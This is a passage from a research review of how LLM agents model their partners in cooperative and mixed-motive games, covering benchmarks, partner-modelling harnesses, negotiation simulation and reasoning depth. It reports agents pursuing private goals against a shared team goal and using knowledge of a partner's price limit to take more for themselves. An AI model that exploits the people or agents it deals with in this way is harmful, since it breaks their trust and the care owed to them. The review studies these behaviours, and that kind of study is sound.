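| **Average** | 19.1 | 18.7 | 45.0 | 5.2 |

Both Gemini models were better at completing standard tasks than at answering questions about them. The way the hard set was made helps explain why the gap appeared there. An AI system wrote new tasks using older ones as examples, and models had failed 90 per cent of the examples used for the hard set, compared with 80 per cent for the standard set. This selected for tasks that models complete badly but not for difficult belief questions, and the questions turned out to be easier for the models. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how hard the tasks are and how hard the questions are.

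Across the seven models, the correlation between questions answered correctly and tasks completed is 0.63 on the standard set and 0.25 on the hard set, and neither is distinguishable from zero. Three models (Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2) had incomplete runs, and Juneja and colleagues counted the missing attempts as failures. Without these three, the correlation is zero on the standard set and 0.95 on the hard set. With so few models, the results are compatible with almost any relationship.

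### Is it partner-modelling or planning?

Juneja and colleagues partly ruled out the possibility that the agents failed because the tasks are hard to plan, even for an agent that understands its teammates perfectly. Before accepting a task, they ran it with every agent's private information revealed to all the others, and rejected the task if the agents still failed. Without this check, 51 per cent of the generated tasks would have been impossible to complete even with full information. The researchers also gave the agents twice as many turns and messages as in this trial run. Trouble moving around the house or handling objects is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures.

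But revealing all the information also removes most of the need to communicate. In the real test, an agent has to plan whom to message, in what order, and which facts to include in its few messages. It could plan badly even if it knew exactly what each teammate knows. To separate planning errors from errors about what teammates know, researchers could give each agent an accurate, constantly updated list of its teammates' knowledge, but keep the limits on rooms and messages. If the agents still failed, poor planning would be the more likely cause.

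Juneja and colleagues also examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to breakdowns in tracking or sharing knowledge. In one, an agent knew which cabinet the picture frame belonged on but spent 15 turns on other jobs before telling anyone. By then, its teammates had guessed wrong and used up their messages. The agent may not have considered that its teammates lacked this information, or it may have known and put off telling them. Juneja and colleagues asked the belief questions only at the end, when the agent's beliefs may have changed, so the answers can't show which explanation is right.

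Some of the other failures are even harder to attribute to partner-modelling. In eight cases, an agent did something useful but never made sure that the relevant teammate knew. The missing message cannot by itself explain these failures, because a task counts as complete when the objects are in the right state, whatever the teammates know. In another example, an agent twice tried to message a teammate it was not allowed to contact, which is more a failure to follow the rules than a misjudgment of a partner.

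### Tests with mixed motives

The models completed about the same share of the hard mixed-motive tasks (5.3 per cent) as of the hard cooperative ones (5.2 per cent), but the mixed-motive results are more ambiguous. In one task, the team needed the fridge open, but one agent had a private goal of keeping it closed. It told its teammates it would close the fridge, then did. Juneja and colleagues interpret this as a failure to foresee how the teammates would react, but the agent may simply have put its own goal first. The score depends on the shared goal, so a selfish agent lowers it even if it understands its teammates well.

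ToM-SSI, a 2025 benchmark by Bortoletto and colleagues, also includes mixed-motive scenarios. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes the benchmark's scenarios as groups of up to four agents that move around, communicate, and either help or obstruct one another. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), models often did worse than people in the mixed-motive scenarios. The models' errors accumulated from what an agent perceives, to what it believes, to what it intends.

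Such scenarios are more like a negotiation than a story about a bag of popcorn is. But comparing models with people cannot show whether the highest-scoring models earn more when they play with a partner.

### When the game scores are wrong

Even a good test cannot predict payoffs that researchers have recorded incorrectly. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun checked 1,855 games between seven models against the raw transcripts and withdrew several findings from the paper's first version, released in March 2026.

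The main problem was a limit of 1,024 tokens on each reply. Reasoning models often reached it before giving an answer, and the software then filled in a move without reporting an error. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, 78 per cent of Kimi K2's replies were empty, and the software recorded each one as a defection. Because its opponents mostly cooperated, Kimi K2 got excellent results, which the first version of the paper attributed to "strategic defection timing." In the MindGames competition, the software had replaced unusable moves with cooperation, so the same fault would have made Kimi K2 look trusting.

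The empty replies also distorted the group averages. Recorded cooperation fell to 76 per cent as the games went on, but among valid replies it stayed between 89 and 95 per cent. In an auction game, the software replaced unusable replies with the equilibrium bid, so a model that gave no usable answer appeared to bid perfectly.

The first version also reported a correlation of −0.95 between skill at judging what a partner knows and skill in a bluffing game. Only four models had enough valid data in both games to compare. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect correlation would have a *p*-value of 2/24, or 0.083, which is above the usual threshold for significance. Pechon-Elkins and Chun concluded that they could not answer the question with their data.

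Another problem is that the wording of the prompt can change which model bluffs more. In the bluffing game, each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. With the original prompt, GPT-4o-mini bluffed on 8 per cent of its low numbers. When the researchers explained the same rules in formal or minimal language, it bluffed on 67 and 65 per cent, respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed on 58 to 59 per cent with all three prompts. It is unclear which difference in wording mattered, because only the original prompt used the word "bluff", and the other two also displayed the range of permitted claims more prominently.

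### Do economic games predict teamwork better?

A model's behaviour in simple games might also predict how well it works in a team. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, had 41 open-weight models play six economic games. They then formed teams from copies of each model and had the teams analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget. Unlike the Hanabi study, this one controlled for model size and scores on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following.

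Behaviour in the games did predict how good the reports were, but more cooperative models did not consistently write better ones. Models that made more effort in Weakest Link wrote more accurate reports, but these were less complete and scored lower on a separate measure of quality. Models that gave more to their group in a public goods game wrote reports that were less accurate and less complete but scored higher on that quality measure.

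Only one behaviour, withdrawing units in a production game, pointed in the same direction for all three measures. Players withdraw units from a shared pool to improve their own work, and the group succeeds only if everyone's work is good enough. Models that withdrew more wrote worse reports. But a model that withdraws 6 units instead of 4 is helping its partners, because if all ten players withdraw the same amount, 6 units each is best, and at 5 units each the whole group fails.

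The statistics are also less certain than they appear. There are only 41 game profiles to compare, one per model, but the main analysis treats 3,473 experimental conditions as if each were separate evidence about them, which makes its margins of error too narrow. The analysis also estimates large, opposite effects on quality for two versions of the same resource game, one with punishment (−0.52) and one without (0.65). This often happens when two predictors largely duplicate each other.

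Even if these predictions are sound, they don't show that games predict teamwork better than theory-of-mind tests do, because Kumar and colleagues did not include such a test. Adding one to the same analysis would be a simple way to compare them. The games are practical because they are quick to run. One round of all six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single run of the science task.

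### The case for asking questions

Direct questions are useful for diagnosis even if they predict payoffs poorly, because they isolate one ability. When an agent fails with a partner, its developers need to know whether to improve its beliefs about the partner or how it uses them.

In *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model play a tailor and a surgeon. They try to choose the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches" without communicating. If both know who the other is, "stitches" is the natural choice because it suits both professions. If only the tailor knows the other's profession, the tailor should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of fabric. If neither knows, the researchers expect both to choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either profession.

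Of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations. When one player knew more than the other, most of the other models did so in only 20 to 30 per cent of games. In failed games of this kind, the models' written reasoning was most often wrong about what the other player knew. But in many other failed games, the models correctly described what both players knew and still did not coordinate. A win rate alone could not distinguish these two problems, which probably need different remedies.

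The ranking of the models is less reliable than the diagnosis. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came first, also wrote the scenarios and analysed the models' reasoning, so the game may favour its associations. Rocca and colleagues also counted only matches on the expected word as proper successes, although players were told only to match. When neither player knows the other's profession, both might sensibly choose "stitches", because it is related to two other words on the list.

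Researchers can also isolate theory of mind by varying the game. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) describes a treasure hunt in which one player knows where the treasure is and the other has to infer it from the first player's movements, expressions and, in some rounds, speech. Versions of the game demand different amounts of theory of mind. If an agent does worse in the versions that demand more, and nothing else differs, difficulty with theory of mind is a likely cause.

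A low score on direct questions can explain a failure, but it can also be misleading. Mixtral's accuracy in predicting its partner fell by more than a third when Riemer and colleagues rephrased the request as a question, and the Gemini models in the simulated house did better than their answers suggested. A low score explains a failure more convincingly when the wrong answer matches the wrong move. For example, if an agent wrongly says that its teammate already knows which cabinet to use, and then does not send a message, the false belief probably caused the failure.

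### What a high score justifies

A high score on a theory-of-mind benchmark shows that a model can work out who knows or wants what when asked in a particular format. If an agent with a high score then fails in a similar situation, its developers have reason to look first at other causes, such as how it reads payoffs, plans its messages or weighs its own interests against its partner's.

A high score on a theory-of-mind benchmark does not justify choosing one model over another to negotiate on someone's behalf. A better way to choose would be to run trial negotiations with several kinds of partner, vary the wording of the instructions and keep the raw transcripts. A theory-of-mind test could then help explain the results.

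A high benchmark score is even weaker evidence that an agent will be good for its partner. In a mixed-motive game, an agent can use what it knows about its partner to take more for itself, as GPT-5 did when it learned its partner's price limit.

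## Does explicit modelling of the partner help?

An agent that can answer questions about its partner may still ignore the answers when it chooses a move. Several research teams have tried to fix this with harness code that makes the model write down an estimate of its partner, check it and plan with it. Simple versions have had mixed results. Social chain-of-thought helped GPT-4 take turns, but the trade-plan template did not improve car deals, and adding probed beliefs to the prompt did not reliably raise payoffs. More elaborate designs test guesses about the partner's strategy, simulate its replies, or estimate how deeply it reasons.

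### Testing guesses about the partner

Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built a GPT-4 agent that treats each guess about its partner as a hypothesis to test. It works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 reads the record of past encounters and writes a guess about the partner's strategy, such as "always defects". The prompt includes the best earlier guesses, so GPT-4 can refine them.
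2. For the new guess and up to five of the best old ones, GPT-4 separately predicts what the partner will do next.
3. After the encounter, the code raises the score of each guess that predicted correctly and lowers the others.
4. GPT-4 plans against the best guess whose score has reached a threshold, or against the newest guess if none has.

If *V* is a guess's score and *r* is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, the code updates the score by

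*V* ← *V* + 0.3 × (*r* − *V*).

A guess that starts at 0 rises to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76 with successive correct predictions, so it needs four in a row to pass the threshold of 0.7. A single wrong prediction lowers even a perfect score of 1 to 0.4, and the guess then needs two correct predictions to pass the threshold again. The method therefore suits partners who behave consistently. If a partner makes a random mistake one time in ten, even the right guess will repeatedly fall below the threshold.

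Cross and colleagues tested the agent in four games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games in which players move around a map. In Melting Pot's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players collect resources that stand for cooperation or defection. When two players meet, each receives a reward that depends on what both have collected. The four games included 30 scenarios in total, with different partners whose strategies the prompt did not describe.

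Three of the comparison agents also used GPT-4. ReAct reasons before it acts, Reflexion also criticises its own past actions, and PlanReAct makes a high-level plan first. OPRE uses reinforcement learning and has no language model. The table shows each agent's average reward across the scenarios in each game.

| Game | Type | Hypothetical Minds | Best other GPT-4 agent | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
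| Rock-paper-scissors, two players | Competitive | 44.9 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, eight players | Competitive | 14.3 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Cooking | Cooperative | 518.0 | 383.7 | 40.0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Mixed-motive | 40.8 | 39.2 | 48.8 |

Testing guesses helped a lot in the competitive and cooperative games, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma it was on average hardly better than ReAct, which has no separate partner model. Hypothetical Minds' advantage there came from partners whose later moves depended on its own. It earned 52.5 with tit for tat, while the next-best agent earned 42.2, and it also outscored the other agents with a partner that defects at first and then switches to tit for tat. But with a partner that cooperates at first and then defects, it earned only 20.9, compared with ReAct's 28.4.

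OPRE's lead in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not clear evidence that it models its partners better. OPRE scored 34.5 to Hypothetical Minds' 21.9 even against a constant defector, where the agent only has to defect. Cross and colleagues suggest that OPRE collects resources more efficiently, while GPT-4 often walks across the map to fetch something that was available nearby.

In two-player rock-paper-scissors, Hypothetical Minds had its largest gains against simple opponents. Against one that always played paper, it earned 59.6, while the next-best agent earned 13.2. But against one that always played whatever would have beaten the agent's last move, it earned 23.2 and PlanReAct earned 21.1, a difference well within the margin of error. A high-level plan seems to have been enough to beat that opponent.

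### Which parts of the method matter?

Cross and colleagues removed parts of the design one at a time in two-player rock-paper-scissors to find out which ones matter. GPT-4 did better when it wrote its guess and its plan in separate answers than in a single one. Scoring the guesses helped further. GPT-4 could find the right guess by reasoning alone, but not consistently. Refining old guesses helped most against the opponent that reacted to the agent's last move. Most of the benefit came from keeping any old guesses at all, and keeping more than three added little. These tests used only a competitive game, so they do not show which part helped with tit for tat.

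A thousand-step episode of this game cost about $10 with Hypothetical Minds and $4 to $8 with the other GPT-4 agents. The partner-modelling steps take eight calls to the model until a guess passes the threshold, and two after that. The agent is therefore cheaper to run once it understands its partner, and it tended to earn less reward in episodes that cost more than $10. The same design running on GPT-3.5 cost $1 per episode but did much worse in every game.

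### When correct predictions support a wrong guess

Judging guesses about its partner by their predictions can mislead an agent in a mixed-motive game, because its own moves influence what it observes. An agent that keeps defecting against tit for tat, as DeepSeek's model did, soon sees only mutual defection. Four rounds of this are enough to validate the guess that the partner always defects. The agent then stops looking for a better guess, and the scoring rule gives it no reason to test this one by cooperating.

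*Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model* (Liu, Zhang and Wen, 2026) reports this kind of loop in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma played by Hypothetical Minds on GPT-4o. The agent kept defecting against tit for tat, even though the original version of the agent had done well with the same kind of partner in Melting Pot. The two tests used different models, payoffs and versions of the game, so the method's success with reciprocators may depend on such details.

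Their own design, the Reflective Hypothetical Mind, adds two steps. After each round, it calculates how much more the agent would have earned with the best reply to the partner's actual move. It then scores each candidate strategy by

(1 − *λ*) × expected payoff − *λ* × regret,

where *λ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to regret. The agent keeps a strategy that is working and otherwise switches to another or asks GPT-4o for a new one.

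The new agent did return to cooperation with tit for tat, but the formula does not explain why. In this game, mutual cooperation pays 6 points each and mutual defection 2, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating therefore has a regret of 4 if the partner cooperated and 2 if the partner defected. Defecting never has any regret, and it has the higher expected payoff as long as the formula treats the partner's moves as fixed. Something else must have led GPT-4o to cooperate, perhaps its written reflections on earlier rounds.

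The benefit again depended on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, plain GPT-4o with a single prompt did about as well overall as the Reflective Hypothetical Mind. GPT-4o earned the most with grim trigger and with two language-model partners. The Reflective Hypothetical Mind earned the most with tit for tat, a constant defector, and a partner that starts cooperating permanently if the agent retaliates. It also did best with most partners in the Battle of the Sexes, where the best reply depends on the partner's next move. It led in rock-paper-scissors and Colonel Blotto too, and its lead in Colonel Blotto grew with the number of troops to divide. Each result is an average of five runs.

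The design requires a separate prediction under each of its three best guesses every round, while plain GPT-4o needs only one call to choose a move. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this extra computation helped little on average.

### Simulating the partner's replies

A negotiator who correctly guesses that its partner "bargains hard" still has to decide what to offer. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), from Google Research and the University of Maryland, describe an agent that tests offers on an imitation of its partner before it sends one. The design is based on fictitious play, a method from game theory in which a player assumes that its partner will choose each move as often as it has in the past, and plays the best reply. Messages in a negotiation rarely repeat word for word, so counting them is useless, and a language model imitates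 the partner instead.

At each of its turns, the agent does the following:

1. A language model reads the transcripts of earlier negotiations with this partner, summarises its behaviour and takes on its role.
2. The agent's own model thinks of five different strategies and writes a message and an offer for each.
3. For each candidate, the code plays out the rest of the negotiation between the agent's model and the imitation partner, and records the agent's payoff.
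4. The agent sends the candidate with the highest simulated payoff.

Access to the transcripts alone did not reliably improve scores. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times and could see all earlier results, their scores in the last five negotiations were mostly no better than in the first five. No fixed style worked best against every partner either. Each of seven prompts, including ones that told the agent to be cunning, act desperate or insist on fairness, did well against some partners and badly against others.

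The researchers told the imitation of the partner to assume the best outcome for the agent whenever it was unsure how the partner would respond. This encourages the agent to try ambitious offers, and if the real partner refuses, the imitation can take the refusal into account next time. In a one-off negotiation, the same optimism could lose the agent a deal.

The imitation's errors add up over the conversation. Suppose that at each of the partner's turns, the probability the imitation gives to any set of replies is within *ε* of the real partner's. Liu and colleagues prove that the error in the expected payoff, as a share of the full payoff range, is then at most *ε* times the number of turns the partner has left. With five turns left and *ε* = 0.1, the estimate could be wrong by half the range in the worst case. In the experiments, the imitation became better at picking the best candidate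 as the record grew.

In the main test, a buyer with a budget of 63 and a seller with a cost of 43 bargained over one price. The table shows how much each method improved on the same model answering directly when the partner ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper gives no unit for these gains, so they are most useful for comparing methods.

| Model and role | Longer thinking | Judge picks a candidate | Simulation within one answer | Full simulation |
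|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | −1.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3, buyer | −0.4 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | 11.2 | 18.1 | 11.1 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | – | −1.8 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | – | 10.6 | 5.3 | 14.7 |

Full simulation ranked first in every row, but the partner model was not always the reason. When Qwen3 was selling, a judge model that simply picked the most promising candidate did almost as well, so most of the gain in that case seems to have come from having several offers to choose between.

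The candidates also had to differ from each other, because even an accurate imitation of the partner is of little use to an agent with only one strategy to test. When the researchers kept the simulation but did not ask for five distinct strategies, Llama 3.3 did slightly worse in both roles than when answering directly, and so did Claude as a buyer.

### The cost of simulation

Playing out each negotiation several times takes far more computation than writing one offer. The table shows how token use and gains changed with the number of candidates, with Gemini as the agent.

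| Candidates | Tokens, compared with answering directly | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 times | 4.3 |
| 4 | 11 times | 12.1 |
| 6 | 22 times | 12.9 |
| 8 | 26 times | 11.6 |
| 10 | 29 times | 12.7 |

Four candidates gave almost all of the gain at less than half the cost of ten. Llama 3.3 improved further, from 8.8 with four candidates to 13.3 with six, but barely after that. The simulations can run in parallel, which limits the delay but doesn't reduce the cost.

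### Who gets the gains?

This buyer and seller bargain only over price, so the partner can gain from the agent's simulations only if simulating leads to a deal that the two would not otherwise have reached.

Liu and colleagues also used a game in which trade creates value. Each agent holds 25 units of a resource that it values at 0.5 each and 5 units of one that it values at 2.5 each. Its partner's holdings and values are the other way round. If they swap all 25 units for 25, each gains 50. If the agent instead got the partner's 25 units for only 5 of its own, it would gain 60 and the partner nothing, so the total gain would fall from 100 to 60.

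An agent that chooses offers by its own simulated payoff will pick the second trade if it expects the partner to accept. In the experiments, however, the two agents' combined payoff was highest when both used simulation, so the method also helped pairs find valuable trades. The total does not show how the agents divided it, and an agent can use a better model of its partner to exploit the partner as well as to cooperate.

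### When two agents reason alike

The imitation partner has habits that the agent can learn, but a real partner may be modelling the agent in the same way. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* how this mutual modelling can go wrong even when both agents have the same goal.

In the simplest game, two agents each choose A or B for 15 rounds. Each gets 5 points if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one, so each can earn at most 75 points. If both have just chosen A, an agent's next move depends on its order of theory of mind.

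| Order | What it expects its partner to do | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Choose A again | Switches to B |
| 1 | Switch to B, as an order-0 agent would | Stays with A |
| 2 | Stay with A, as an order-1 agent would | Switches to B |

Two order-0 agents both switch to B, then both switch back to A, and never score. Two order-1 agents each wait for the other to switch. An order-0 and an order-2 agent also both switch, although one reasons two levels deeper than the other. An order-1 agent paired with an order-0 or order-2 agent scores at once, and the pair can then repeat the same moves for the rest of the game.

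Mu and colleagues ran each pairing 30 times with Llama 3.3 70B. Aligned pairs, whose orders differed by one, earned 75 points every time. Misaligned pairs earned nothing when each agent saw only its partner's last move. When agents saw how often their partner had chosen each option, misaligned pairs averaged between 0 and 22 points, because random variation sometimes broke the pattern.

The harness imposed these orders, so the experiment shows the effects of a mismatch, not how deeply Llama reasons without an imposed order. With only two options, it matters only that one agent switches and the other stays. An order-3 agent would also stay with A, so it would suit an order-0 partner just as well as an order-1 agent does.

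The mismatch also mattered in tasks with more possible moves. In a narrow passage where one agent had to step aside for the other, aligned pairs finished in 7 to 8 steps, while misaligned pairs nearly always hit the 30-step limit. In a shared kitchen, aligned pairs delivered a soup in 44 to 51 steps and misaligned pairs took 84 to 100 on average, counting failures as 100.

These tasks are all fully cooperative. In a mixed-motive game, the agents might also disagree over which of them should reason more deeply. In the Battle of the Sexes, suppose an order-0 player picks its own favourite, and an order-1 player expects this and goes along with it. Two order-0 players fail to coordinate, and so do two order-1 players, since each picks the other's favourite. An order-0 player and an order-1 player do coordinate, but the order-0 player gets 10 points and the order-1 player only 7, so each player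 would prefer to be the one that does not think about its partner.

### Estimating the partner's depth

To avoid a mismatch, Mu and colleagues built an adaptive agent that models three hypothetical partners, one of each order. Before each move, the agent uses each model to predict what the real partner will do. It picks one prediction, favouring the orders that have been wrong least often, and chooses the move that fits it best. It then compares all three predictions with what the partner did.

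The researchers tried two rules for picking an order. Follow-the-Leader picks the order with the fewest errors so far. Hedge gives each order a weight, multiplies the weight by about 0.37 after each error, and picks an order at random in proportion to the weights. Suppose the partner is an order-1 agent and the other two orders give wrong predictions every round. Hedge picks order 1 with a probability of 33 per cent at first, 58 per cent after one round, 79 per cent after two and 91 per cent after three.

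Follow-the-Leader earned 75 points with order-0 and order-2 partners, and 70 with order-1 partners. The 5-point difference is consistent with an agent that initially assumes order 0 and loses one round before correcting itself. But two Follow-the-Leader agents paired together scored 0 points. They had the same information and followed the same rule, so they switched their assumptions about each other at the same time in every round. Two Hedge agents averaged 64 to 68 points because their random choices eventually differed.

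Much simpler rules also work in this game. An agent that repeats its move after each success and flips a coin after each failure would average about 70 points, whether paired with a copy of itself or with any fixed-order agent. That is slightly more than two Hedge agents earned together. The two-option game therefore shows that a mismatch can be harmful, but not that fixing it requires theory of mind.

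The evidence for the adaptive agent is stronger on the harder tasks. In the shared kitchen with a mix of partners, it averaged 48 to 49 steps, compared with 56 to 65 for fixed-order agents, although a reinforcement-learning agent that did not model its partner's depth also took 49. The adaptive agent also needs more computation. Predicting an order-0 partner takes one call to the model, an order-1 partner two and an order-2 partner three, so a single move can take seven calls, including one for the agent's own choice.

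Matching the partner's depth matters less when there are many good moves or when agents behave less predictably. Mu and colleagues added a third option to their first game and made Llama's choices more random. Misaligned pairs then averaged 35 to 66 points and aligned pairs 47 to 74, compared with 50 for choosing at random.

### Do language models reason at a fixed depth?

An adaptive agent is useful only if it can learn how deeply its partners reason. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, a working draft from June 2026, Teo argues that a language model's depth of reasoning stays fixed throughout a game. Economists call this depth "level-k", which is much the same idea as the order of theory of mind. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

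In the first game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects an average of 50 picks 33, a player who expects others to pick 33 picks 22, and so on. Larger models generally guessed lower, which suggests deeper reasoning, but the largest picked 44.4 almost every time. Since 44.4 is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, this model may have reasoned two steps down from 100 instead of starting at 50. Researchers therefore need to know where a player's reasoning started before they can infer its depth from a guess.

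The stronger evidence comes from a public goods game with four players and ten rounds. Each player gets 20 tokens a round, and each token contributed to the pool returns 0.4 tokens to every player. People's contributions fell by an average of 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' average contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round at every model size. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but usually contributed as much as before when the prompt marked the last round. Teo concludes that the models recall a level of reasoning associated with the kind of game and do not revise it as they play.

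However, contributions are an ambiguous measure of reasoning. An agent that values the others' payoffs may contribute in the last round even if it predicts exactly what they will do. Newer models also behave differently. In Affonso's tests, Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating in the last round, and in Sohail and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors games, GPT-5 did well against opponents with three different depths of reasoning. A fixed depth may be a limitation of small models from 2024.

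Even strong models may reason about a partner only to a limited depth, though. Wang and colleagues classed people and all four language models in their rock-paper-scissors study as level-1 players. This classification fits the players' limited success against bots that also searched for patterns.

A harness can also impose a reasoning depth that suits only some partners. In *SOM*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to test an agent that reasons at a fixed number of levels in a competitive game where players try to guess 80 per cent of the group's average. It won 84 per cent of games against plain GPT-4o agents but only 42 per cent against opponents who used a mix of reasoning methods. Their own agent, which learned how its opponents made decisions, won 80 per cent and 64 per cent respectively.

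### Is the partner model the weak point?

A more accurate partner model raises an agent's payoff only if the agent can use it. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested this with GPT-5.4 in a zero-sum game of hide-and-seek. Each player chooses one of two actions, and the seeker wins if the actions match. Some opponents formed expectations about the agent's next move, and because all the opponents were programs, the researchers knew exactly what those expectations were.

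GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 66.7 per cent of 54 decisions when it had to estimate the program's expectation itself, and in 96.3 per cent when the researchers supplied the true expectation. In a larger set of games, its estimates were less accurate than guessing 50 per cent every time, and asking for them did not reliably improve its predictions of the program's next move. GPT-5.4 therefore struggled mainly to work out what its opponent believed. Llama-3, by contrast, often chose badly in Riemer and colleagues' experiments even when the prompt contained its partner's next move.

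Making a model write down a prediction before it acts can also do harm. When prompted this way, GPT-5.4 gained 9.0 points per 50-round match as a hider but showed no clear gain as a seeker. Qwen2.5-32B, as a seeker, lost 26.8 points per match against a program that repeats its move after a win and switches after a loss. The Qwen runs were less carefully matched, but a large loss is plausible if a wrong prediction determines the move. Xie and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model until its stated predictions and actions agreed more than 99 per cent of the time, but its predictions were still worse than a constant guess.

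Cao and colleagues' results suggest that accurate predictions can help an agent considerably when it does use them. Their agent draws a graph of what influences an opponent's decision, uses it to predict the next move, and saves the reasoning behind its correct predictions. In the guessing game, a simple graph cut the prediction error from 43.0 to 30.4 per cent and raised the win rate from 4 to 19 per cent. Adding intermediate steps, such as what the opponent believes, cut the error only slightly further, to 27.1 per cent, but raised the win rate to 51 per cent. Because only the closest guess wins, a small improvement in prediction can raise the win rate substantially.

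An explicit partner model is most likely to help if the partner is stable enough to learn about, the agent acts on its predictions, and the depth of reasoning fits the partner. Developers can easily test the second condition before building a model by telling the agent the true strategy of a scripted partner. If the agent plays no better with that information, teaching it to make more accurate predictions is unlikely to help.

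## How can a misreading be told apart from a selfish choice?

Suppose an agent in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma defects on a partner who has always cooperated. The agent may wrongly expect the partner to betray it. It may correctly expect the partner to keep cooperating, but overlook the retaliation that its own defection will provoke. Or it may have worked out that this partner never retaliates, and prefer the 10 points for defecting to the 8 for cooperating. The move is the same in each case, but the first calls for better information about the partner, the second for better planning, and the third for a different goal.

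An agent can also make a good move while misreading its partner. When the partner moved at random, Das and Dube's model identified the partner's strategy with an accuracy of only 0.26, yet it chose the best move with a probability of 0.87. The best move was to defect, which the model tended to do anyway when it was unsure.

### Four tests

Researchers can tell a misreading from a selfish choice by asking the agent what it believes, or by changing one part of the situation and checking whether the agent's move changes. The table shows the results expected under each explanation.

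| Test | Wrong belief | Right belief, badly used | Selfish preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a prediction | Prediction is wrong, but the move suits it | Prediction is right, but the move costs the agent points | Prediction is right, and the move earns the agent the most |
| Tell the agent its partner's strategy | Agent's own payoff rises | Agent keeps losing points | Agent defects wherever it is safe |
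| Show a different history | Move changes with the record | Move changes little, or in ways that don't pay | Agent cooperates only if the record suggests that it will pay |
| Make cooperation pay best whatever the partner does | Agent cooperates | Agent may still defect | Agent cooperates |

In a repeated game, a player has to predict how its partner would respond to each possible move, except in the last round, when there are no later moves to influence. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models play 20-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against scripted partners and asked how likely the partner was to cooperate next. With generous partners, GPT-5.2 always defected in the last round and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. When GPT-5.2 defected, its estimates of that likelihood ranged from 0.16 to 0.88 on a scale from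 0 to 1, depending on the partner's reputation and facial expression. Defecting in that round earned 7 points instead of 5 against a cooperator and 3 instead of 2 against a defector, so GPT-5.2's play is consistent with a selfish choice at any of these estimates. Trust alone can't explain Claude's cooperation, which must reflect a different disposition or a failure to treat the last round differently.

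Telling an agent its partner's strategy best separates misreading from selfishness when the agent is tested with two kinds of partner. With the payoffs used by Akata and colleagues and a 90 per cent chance of another round, a selfish agent that knows its partner plays tit for tat should cooperate, because cooperation earns an average of 80 points and constant defection earns 55. If it knows that its partner always cooperates, it should defect, which earns 100 points instead of 80. An informed agent that defects against both partners is therefore making a mistake with the first, and one that defects only against the second is probably selfish. GPT-4 defected after the researchers had told it that its partner would defect just once. Those defections fit selfishness better than misreading, because that partner never retaliated.

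Researchers can test whether the record of past rounds affects an agent's choice by changing that record, as Liu and colleagues did when they replaced old rounds with invented cooperation. De Melo's team told the models about the partner's reputation before play, and varied it independently of the partner's strategy and facial expressions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 together cooperated 61.9 per cent of the time with partners of good reputation and 41.5 per cent with partners of bad reputation, though both kinds of partner followed the same strategies. This doesn't show that the models are unselfish, because a selfish agent also cooperates more when it thinks its partner will reciprocate. DeepSeek's small model did the opposite, defecting more as it became surer that its partner always cooperated, which is more revealing because distrust doesn't easily explain it.

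The last test in the table uses a Harmony game, in which neither greed nor distrust is a reason to defect. Three older models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time in de Melo and colleagues' version, while the three newer models cooperated every time. GPT-4o wrote that defecting was probably "safer" with a partner who had a competitive reputation. That reasoning is sound in a Prisoner's Dilemma but doesn't apply in a Harmony game. Some of the older models' defections in ordinary dilemmas may therefore have come from misunderstanding the payoffs.

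### When helping costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed the conflict of interest in a different way, by making help free. Ten copies of a model work at an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists who holds each piece. Asking and sending are free, and a sender keeps the information it sends. An agent earns $10,000 for each task it submits, but its instructions are to maximise the whole group's revenue. A simple program that always asks, always sends and submits immediately completes about 204 tasks.

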